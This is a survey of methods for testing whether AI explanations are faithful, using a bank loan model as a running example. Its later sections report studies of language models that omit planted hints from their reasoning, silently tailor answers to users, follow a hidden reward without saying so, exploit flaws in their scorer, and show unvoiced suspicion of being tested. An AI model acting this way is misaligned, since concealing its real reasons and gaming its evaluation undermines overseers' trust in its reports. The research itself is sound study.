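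Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models, averaging their scores and reporting a tie when the average does not separate two features. A tie need not be hard to understand, since the bank could say that income and the debt ratio overlap too much to rank. The bank can keep using its original model for decisions, but the average then describes 25 models, only one of which refused the applicant. The average suits an auditor who wants to know what the bank's training procedure tends to produce, but the applicant needs to know what the model that refused her relied on, even if another training run would have given a different answer.

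## Tests of whether explanations match the model's computation

The proofs show that simple explanations of some models must contain errors. Researchers have to run tests to find out how badly a particular explanation misdescribes a particular model. They can do this testing without human readers, because they can run a model thousands of times on slightly changed versions of the same case.

### Removing the features an explanation names

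If a decision depended on certain features, the output should change when testers remove them. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of test data for language models, turned this idea into two measures. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that a model gives to its chosen output for the input *x*, and let *r* be the features that the explanation names. Then

comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

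sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the output depended on the named features. Low sufficiency is also good, despite its name, because it means those features alone were enough to produce the output.

Suppose the bank's network gives a probability of 0.9 to refusing an applicant. Testers remove a feature by replacing it with the value for a typical approved applicant. The probability falls to 0.3 when they remove her ZIP code and to 0.8 when they remove her missed payments. It is 0.8 when they keep only the ZIP code and 0.3 when they keep only the missed payments. Suppose a second network also receives the branch where she applied, which reveals nearly as much about where she lives. Removing only the ZIP code does not change the second network's probability, because the branch still provides information about her location.

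| Network | Reason named | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without branch | ZIP code | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Without branch | Missed payments | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| With branch | ZIP code | 0 | 0.1 |
| With branch | Missed payments | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For the first network, both measures show that the letter blaming missed payments is unfaithful. For the second, that letter scores better than the ZIP code on comprehensiveness but worse on sufficiency. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A third measure, which checks whether feature scores predict how much the output changes when the input changes, can disagree with either.

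Many methods score every word instead of naming a few, so DeYoung and colleagues removed the top-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words in turn and averaged the results. They also tested random scores for comparison. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues later found comprehensiveness and sufficiency better than other measures at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. This is a weak test, because an explanation can beat random scores and still miss the main reason for a decision.

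### How deletion creates unnatural inputs

Some tests of explanations delete words from a text, such as a film review, and measure how the model's confidence changes. A review with most of its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so some researchers worried that testers could not tell whether confidence fell because the text had lost information or because it looked strange. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reply in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that for a single trained model the cause is clear, since the testers changed only the words. Their concern is instead that the model never learned how to treat such texts, so its output on them depends partly on accidents such as its random initial weights.

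Their example is a model that classifies single words as positive or negative. Testers remove the word by replacing it with a blank symbol that never occurred in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the blank, which the training data did not shape.

Hase and colleagues tried to fix this by training models on extra copies of each text with most of the words removed at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of only 0.7 points and raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. On a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the best explanations from a random search had an average comprehensiveness of 56 points out of 100 for the standard models and 32 for the retrained ones. Part of that difference may arise because retraining can change which words a model relies on. But Hase and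 colleagues also point out that it is easier to find words whose removal drives a standard model's confidence to an extreme.

The same experiments show that a developer could easily score well on these tests without learning much. A method that tried random sets of words and kept the best one beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons.

The value that testers substitute for a feature can change which feature looks more important, even in a model simple enough to check by hand. Suppose the bank's point score is used for an applicant with an income of $50,000 and two missed payments. Setting her income to zero changes her score by 10 points, and setting her missed payments to zero changes it by 6, so income looks more important. But changing her income by $10,000 moves the score by 2 points, while changing her missed payments by one moves it by 3, so missed payments look more important.

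Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this for linear models. Replacing features with zeros gives the best scores to methods that take a feature's value into account as well as its weight, while adding random noise gives the best scores to methods that use the weights alone. They also tested more than 15 explanation methods on a standard image-recognition network, using over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on what they replaced the deleted pixels with, such as black, noise or an average color.

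A good replacement for an image region would erase the information there and leave the image looking natural. None of the usual replacements did both, and those that erased more information also made the images look less natural. Picard and colleagues designed a replacement for each network by generating images that produce almost no activity in its second-to-last layer. This improved the trade-off but did not eliminate it.

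*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that the usual tests for chatbots and similar models can treat explanation methods unfairly, because the same procedure may delete more information for one method than for another. It adjusts the scores for the expected loss.

### Randomizing the model

Testers can also change the model rather than the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that a saliency map of a trained network should look different from a map of the same network with random weights. They replaced the weights of an image-recognition network with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized over 95 percent of the training labels but did no better than chance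 on new images, so if saliency maps explain what a network has learned, the maps of these networks should differ from those of a normally trained one.

Plain gradient maps, the basic kind of saliency map, changed substantially in both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses one of the network's last layers to highlight broad regions. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative signals as it works backward through the network, gave almost the same map however many layers Adebayo and colleagues had randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. A radiologist might find such a map convincing because it traces an organ neatly, but a network that had learned nothing about disease could produce nearly the same one.

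The maps from two other methods still showed the shape of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the model's layers. But when they took into account whether each pixel counted for or against the label, the correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began.

A method that passes may still be unfaithful. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change whenever the weights did. Failure is not conclusive either, because the result depends on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

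### Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the model's

Testers can measure a surrogate model's fidelity directly because it makes predictions. For a list of features, which makes no predictions, Subhash and colleagues note that one can run the original model on the listed features alone and use its output as the explanation's prediction, as the sufficiency test does.

For models that predict a number, Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measures the fidelity of a linear surrogate *g* to a network *f* as

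fidelity = 1 − (average of (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))²) / (variance of *f*(*x*))

A value of 1 means the surrogate always matches the network, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs. It accounted for 87 percent of the variation in costs, compared with 78 percent for a linear model trained on the same records. A linear surrogate trained to imitate the network had a fidelity of 0.92 but accounted for only 67 percent of the variation in actual costs. The surrogate missed 8 percent of the network's behavior, which is almost as large as the network's 9-point advantage over the linear model. Someone who studied the surrogate would learn roughly what the network predicts, but not why it predicts better than the linear model.

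The surrogate could be expected to do worse than the linear model, because training on the actual costs gives the linear model the smallest squared error that any linear model can have on its training records. The surrogate may still be a good account of the network, since fidelity measures how closely its predictions match the network's, not the actual costs. The result matters most to people who want to know what the network has discovered, or whether a bank gains enough accuracy from a network to justify its opacity.

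A second experiment used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the models on the middle 80 percent of the income range and tested them inside and outside it. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in the middle and among the richest 10 percent. The network's errors were smaller than the surrogate's in the middle but larger among the richest, a reversal that the fidelity scores did not reveal.

### What a cleaned-up saliency map describes

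Plain gradient maps react to the network's weights, as they should, but they often look like scattered speckles. Methods such as SmoothGrad tidy them by averaging the maps for many noisy copies of an image. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the tidy map describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. They call the difference the explanation gap:

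gap = ∫ ‖∇*f*(*x*) − ∇*f̃*(*x*)‖² d*x*

Here *f* is the network, *f̃* is the smoother function, and ∇ gives the rate at which the output changes with each pixel. The formula squares the difference between the two sets of rates and adds up the results over all inputs.

People don't normally write *f̃* down, so Mehrpanah and colleagues estimate the gap from how much a map's fine detail changes when a method cleans it up. In a network trained on a small set of photographs, the plain map had a detail score of 0.390. SmoothGrad reduced it to 0.286, a gap of 0.104. They then trained a similar network, replacing the usual function, which turns every negative number into zero, with one that responds gradually. This network's plain map scored 0.202, so it was simpler than the first network's cleaned-up map, and its gap was zero because no method had cleaned it up.

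The result suggests that designers can sometimes avoid the trade-off by changing the model instead of the explanation, although the smoother networks usually took longer to train. Mehrpanah and colleagues also used smoothness as a stand-in for intelligibility and did not show the maps to readers. Their estimate of the gap depends on how much fine detail a map contains and not on where the detail is, so a map shifted to the wrong part of the image could have a gap of zero.

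### Explanations that experts and removal tests both favor

The ERASER data include words and sentences that people marked as the evidence for each answer, so DeYoung and colleagues could measure both plausibility and faithfulness. On five of the seven datasets, attention weights agreed best with the human markings, but another method had higher comprehensiveness. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and 0.129 for comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.280 and 0.187. On the other two datasets, LIME led on both measures. In one of these, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, LIME scored 0.513 for agreement and 0.437 for comprehensiveness, against 0.395 and 0.105 for attention. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also reports a trade-off between comprehensiveness and human agreement for explanations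 that show how phrases interact.

Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They explained the decisions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models they had trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, identify what a user wants from a voice assistant, and sort newsgroup posts by topic. One of their methods was the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect on the output over every order in which the features could be added. They used GPT-4, a chatbot, as the expert that ranked the words by importance. On the first two tasks, they compared its rankings with those of one human researcher and found correlations between 0.71 and 0.86.

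Shapley values and LIME did best overall on the faithfulness tests, and on the first two tasks their four most important words overlapped with GPT-4's by more than 60 percent. These were the results for BERT on newsgroup posts:

| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.89 | −0.06 |
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
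| Attention weights | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.22 | 0.61 |

Chance could account for some of the overlap. The texts in the first two tasks averaged seven to nine words, so two people each picking four words at random would agree on about half their picks. The full rankings correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. Shapley values and LIME also have a built-in advantage on these tests, because both compute their scores by removing words and measuring the effect on the output.

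GPT-4 had access only to the text and the predicted label, not to BERT's weights. Yet on film reviews and newsgroup posts, the words it chose scored better on the removal tests than those chosen by methods that use BERT's gradients or attention weights. This is probably because BERT had learned to use the same words an informed reader would. When a model does this, a plausible explanation of its predictions will often be faithful too.

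### Training a model to give human-like reasons

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied models whose training data made them likely to rely on different features than an expert would. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a shortcut to the training images. The shortcut was a colored square in the corner, a type of background or a tint over the whole image. It matched the correct label up to 95 percent of the time, so a model could do well without using the clothes.

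Dembinsky and colleagues trained two kinds of image-recognition network, ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and used the outline of each garment to guide them. They measured the plausibility of a saliency map as the share of its total importance that fell on the garment. One approach penalized a network if its map placed importance outside the outline. This raised plausibility by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points on images where the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Another approach did not penalize the maps, but gave the network extra training images with everything except the garment blanked out. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility.

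The fidelity test removed pixels from the most important to the least, according to the map, and then in the reverse order. If a map is faithful, the network should change its answer early in the first case and late in the second. The results followed no clear pattern. Penalizing the maps raised fidelity in some settings, mostly for gradient-based explanations, while training on blanked-out images often lowered it for ResNet18.

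In one case, the colored square matched the label 95 percent of the time and ResNet18 received all the forms of guidance together. The network became more accurate without the shortcut and relied more on the garment. Its maps became much more plausible, but their fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps' emphasis shifted toward the garment more than the network's reliance did. The network still responded to the square, which the new maps understated. Before the guidance, a map that highlighted the square would have looked absurd to an expert but described the network correctly.

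### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. Lu and Ma used networks trained on ordinary tasks, where the words experts would choose are usually the ones that predict the answer. Dembinsky and colleagues gave their networks a cue that was easier to use than the evidence a person would look at. Testers can learn little about faithfulness from agreement with experts unless they already know which kind of model they have, and they often want an explanation in order to find that out.

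The studies also use "plausibility" to mean agreement with different things, such as marked sentences, a chatbot's ranking or the outline of a shirt. Agreement with any of these doesn't show that anyone understood the model. A reader could agree that "wonderful" is the key word in a review and still be unable to predict what the model would do if the review said "hardly wonderful."

Measures of faithfulness can disagree because they test different claims. Of the eight that Shanklin and colleagues analyze, some test whether an explanation's scores predict changes in the model's output, some whether disturbing the named features changes the output, and some whether those features are enough to support it. A list of important features does not specify which of these senses of "important" applies. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that testers should choose a measure based on what the explanation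 is for, rather than look for one that is correct in every case.

They illustrate this with a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal letter. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The method uses a form of Shapley value, which divides the 4 points equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons lists the late payments and the recent applications. But correcting either the short history or the heavy use of credit would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either reason in the letter would. The letter is faithful if its reasons are presented as a division of responsibility for the score, but not if they are presented as the single changes that would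 help most. If the bank had recorded the applicant's use of credit wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it.

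## Tests of explanations written in ordinary language by AI models

Suppose the bank replaces its network with a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. A loan officer pastes in an application and asks for a decision with reasons. The model outputs "Refuse" and a clear paragraph about the applicant's missed payments. Researchers call such a text a self-explanation, because the same model produced both the decision and the reasons. The officer needs no training to read it and can ask for a simpler version, so it is highly intelligible, but finding out whether it is faithful is much harder.

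### Why fluent text is the hardest case

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, then reward it for answers that people prefer or that an automated checker marks as correct. Neither stage compares the reasons a model gives with the computation behind its answer. Lenders often refuse people loans because of missed payments, so a model can learn to cite missed payments in refusal letters whether or not they affected its decision.

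In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) describe language models' self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful. Language models tend to agree with their users, so the reasons they give often fit what the reader already believes. Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model cannot report on its own decision process, because it writes the explanation by the same process as the answer and has no separate information about that process. This conclusion is premature, because a model that explains an answer it has just given can still draw on the internal numbers it computed for that answer. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

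Some models write out their reasons step by step before answering, in a text called a chain of thought. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought because this improves their results in mathematics and science. The steps can affect the answer, since the model uses its earlier text as input. But the text may leave out something that affected the answer or include steps that did not. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short or added mistakes to them, then checked whether the answer changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the answer depended on the written steps much more in some tasks than in others.

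### Planting a hint

Testers usually don't know why a model gave an answer, but they can supply a cause themselves and see whether the explanation mentions it. Young did this with multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
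3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the model's text acknowledges the hint.

The bank could run the same test by adding "My manager would refuse this one" to an application the model had approved. If the model then rejects the application and its explanation cites only missed payments, the explanation omits what changed the decision.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 by biasing models toward certain answers, for instance by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted, but their step-by-step explanations did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tried six types of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent.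 The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

Young's own experiment tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with the same six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought 69.7 percent of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and depended little on model size. Among the types of hint, the rate was highest, at 79.4 percent, for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key. It was 53.9 percent for the professor's opinion and 35.5 percent for statements that the model had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation.

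These figures do not show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in the earlier one. Young thinks the difference is probably due to his more explicit hints, his broader criteria and possible changes to the model between the tests.

The criteria can make a large difference. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared ways of classifying the same responses. One procedure searched for keywords, then used a panel of models to classify unclear cases. It found acknowledgment in 82.6 percent of responses, while a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, found it in 69.7 percent. For the professor hint, the first procedure counted 883 responses as faithful that Claude did not, while Claude counted only two that the first procedure did not. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under one method and seventh under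 the other. One likely reason for the disagreement is that a response can mention the professor and then argue for C on other grounds. A keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

Most users read only the final answer, which usually mentions the hint much less often than the chain of thought does. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that in 55.4 percent of 10,506 such cases the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer, while the opposite happened in 0.5 percent. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation may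 be that a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

### Hints that models come across while working

An AI agent may find information about its user in emails or files it opens, as well as in the user's request. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights on questions where people's values differ, such as a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt contained evidence of the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them. The evidence was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, which an agent uses to fetch a file or run a search.

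Gema and colleagues took the answers that matched the user's views and counted how many chains of thought contained an explicit decision to tailor the answer, not just a mention of those views. For all 15 models, such decisions were less common when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less common when the model had to infer the views. The difference between the user's message and the tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The raw material from which models had to infer the views was a little harder to interpret than the summaries, but the gap between the two remained when the researchers compared examples that models had rated as about equally clear.

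The researchers also told the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and state how it had shaped the answer. For each model, they measured how often an answer followed the user's views without the model stating that it had decided to follow them. The instruction narrowed the gap between messages and tools for seven models but widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less open about evidence in the user's message.

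Gema and colleagues included only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the evidence. But each question had only two sides, so a model that took a position might have chosen the user's side anyway. Some of the answers they counted as following the user's views may therefore have had another cause.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation may omit one influence and still describe others correctly. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to look more closely at C and find an argument that does affect its choice. Citing that argument would be accurate, but a reader who wants to know why the model switched from A to C also needs to know about the professor's opinion. The hint test is therefore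 best at catching omissions that matter for explaining why a model changed its answer.

Chance can affect the result too. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may give different answers to the same question, and a change as small as a missing comma can alter its output. A model that was about equally likely to answer A or C might switch when the tester adds any sentence. Young reduced this problem by using settings that make the output as repeatable as possible, but asked each question without a hint only once.

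Even when a chain of thought leaves nothing out, readers may not be able to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance by restarting a model 50 times from that point and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, two steps that look equally important on the page had very different results. When the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup and should check again, the probability of its final answer did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

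Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the steps that mattered. The more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by noise in the measurements. A model trained for the task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but not when it was right. This may be partly because important steps were rare. On easier problems, the model solving them would often have reached the same answer from any point, so no single step was decisive. The reasoning could still have been useful, since each restarted run also wrote out its own steps. The experiments mostly used small models and mathematics problems, so the results may differ for larger models or other tasks.

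### Predicting the model's answer to a related question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that hint tests will become less informative as newer models stop being swayed by hints. The models Young tested still switched to the hinted answer in 20 to 45 percent of runs on average. Mayne and colleagues wanted to measure what an explanation reveals as well as what it hides. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will behave in similar cases.

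Suppose the bank's model refuses an applicant with two missed payments and $20,000 of debt. An observer sees the application and the refusal, and must predict the decision for a similar applicant with one missed payment. The observer makes one prediction without the model's explanation and another after reading it. The bank then runs the model on the second applicant to see which predictions were right. Over many such pairs, the score is

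normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the score is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 30 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean that the observer got every prediction right with the explanations, and a negative score would mean that the explanations made the observer less accurate.

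Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They drew 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas on the road. The two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. In most of the datasets, both cases were real records, which avoids the unnatural inputs that make many removal tests unreliable. They used five language models as observers, including some of the 18, and averaged the observers' results.

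Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalized gain of 11 to 37 percent. The gain varied by subject, from 6 percent for the moral dilemmas to 43 percent for diabetes. Results were similar when the observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for the user. Larger models did better in the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

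A perfect score was out of reach because the models did not always give the same answer to the same question. Mayne and colleagues calculated that an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 78 percent. The actual score was 36 percent, so random variation accounts for less than half of the shortfall.

Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15.1 percent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 percent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped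 the men and the women, it swerved and killed the men again, although anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would drive on.

Unlike that case, most of the failures did not look like hidden bias. In the income data, explanations were misleading more often when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. The models seem to have had more trouble describing how they used complicated, relevant facts.

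### How much of the gain comes from self-knowledge

An explanation might help an observer because it is sensible, even if it contains no inside information about the model. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
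|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanation was better than an outsider's in every family, and the differences were too consistent to be due to chance. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of their own decisions, which counts against Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that they have none. However, the outsider's explanation provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain, so another capable model could guess most of the helpful information from the case and the answer. In Lu and Ma's experiment, GPT-4 similarly succeeded in naming the words that mattered to another model without seeing its weights. An outsider's guess can still be correct, since models trained on similar text may decide in similar ways. But a bank that wants to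 know whether its own model is unusual would rely mainly on the remaining 5 to 12 percent of the gain.

The score, like fidelity, can be high even when the stated reason is wrong. In the city where rich and poor live in separate districts, an explanation that blames low income would help an observer predict the decisions of a model that uses only ZIP codes. The test can also miss an influence that is the same in both cases. If the manager's opinion appears in both applications, the observer may predict both refusals correctly without knowing that the opinion caused them. A hint test would be more likely to detect the opinion's influence.

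Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score is an average and cannot guarantee that any particular explanation is safe to rely on. They tested only choices between two answers, in situations where the models had no obvious reason to misreport. The observers were also AI models, so the result does not show that people would make better predictions.

### Translating a model's internal state into English

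Rewarding a model for stated reasoning that looks honest can make that reasoning less informative about the model's computation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic trained one model to describe another's internal state, rather than asking the other model for its reasons. They scored each description by how much of that state it preserved.

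When a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each word into a long list of numbers called an activation. A natural language autoencoder translates an activation into English and back. The first part, the verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Engineers insert the activation where the copy would normally receive a word and instruct it to describe the activation, which it does in four or five short passages. The second part, the reconstructor, is another copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It estimates the original activation from the English text alone.

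The score is the fraction of variance explained:

score = 1 − (average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance between the original activations and their mean)

Like Eshbaugh's measure of fidelity, the score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always returning the mean. If the average squared distance is 10 between the original activations and their mean, and 3 between the rebuilt activations and the originals, the score is 0.7. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' systems for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

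Both parts learn at the same time. Training adjusts the reconstructor so that its numbers come closer to the originals. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kinds of description that led to good reconstructions.

This score can be high even if the text is unreadable or unrelated to the activation's meaning. The two copies could develop a private code in which "carrot" stood for a particular pattern of numbers. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to keep the text readable in two other ways.

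Training began with a warm start. The researchers took activations from the ends of short texts and had Claude Opus 4.5 write what a language model might be thinking about at those points. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations and the reconstructor to do the reverse, which alone gave a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. The rest of the training included a penalty, separate from the reconstruction error, that grows as the verbalizer's word choices move away from those it learned in the warm start. The readable English therefore comes from another model's guesses and a penalty for moving too far from them. The summaries kept their short paragraphs and topic headings through the rest of the training, although the quality of the writing declined.

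Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by rewording the descriptions, translating them into French and changing the order of their passages. The score fell only slightly, which suggests the reconstructor mostly used the ordinary meaning of the text. The researchers also checked the descriptions against facts they already knew, such as a user's occupation, which the model could infer from a conversation. The descriptions became more informative over training, though sometimes only a little. On one of the five tests, the result for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent.

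But the descriptions contained many false statements, and these did not become less common with training. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentioned. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighboring words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and checking important findings by other methods.

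### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a text can contain enough information to rebuild an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims: that an internal state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately," and that this state is the model's decision to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If so, deleting the second claim would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only if the new words changed the rebuilt activation.

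Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some evidence that the score favors the truth, because deleting true statements from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all these statements were about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it. Deleting false statements also did more damage if they were related to the text than if they were unrelated, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the right region of numbers rather than truth.

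The best evidence on the other side comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the internal state of Claude Opus 4.6. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it." The description of its activation at the end of that line suggested it was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit." They edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation. The change worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

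This might only show that adding the idea of a mouse makes a model more likely to write "mouse." A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the description of its internal state did. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, the model gave odd numbers more often. A random change had a smaller effect. The edit named a cause rather than the desired answer, so it is better evidence that the description captured something the model was using. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behavior, and the result did not seem to hold on the public version of the model.

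Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words pointed to states that affected the output. They deny that this vindicates the reconstruction score, because the intervention, not the score, tested the claim. They also think it remains open whether the state was a belief about rewards or just a representation of the instructions. This seems right, but a developer who wants to know what affected the answer may not need to know which it was.

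The objection is most serious when no independent check is available. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found such signs in more than 5 percent of the responses. On 7 of those 10, the model never voiced the suspicion. The signs became rarer when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the model did suspect a test. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that merely registers artificial wording would also become rarer with more realistic prompts.

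Šekrst and Geld propose that users separate the part of a description that identifies a state from the part that claims what the state does, and treat the second part as a hypothesis until someone has tested it by changing the state. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, an announcement for general readers, presented the method as a way of turning "Claude's thoughts into text." Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who reads this will treat the descriptions as testimony. The technical paper makes a more modest claim, and its main examples all include a check by another method.

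### Judging self-explanations by what people can do with them

A description with false details can still be useful to someone who can check it. In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, an AI auditor examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. With the English descriptions, the auditor could discover this root cause of the model's behavior without seeing the training data. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the users for Russian speakers. The developers then found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

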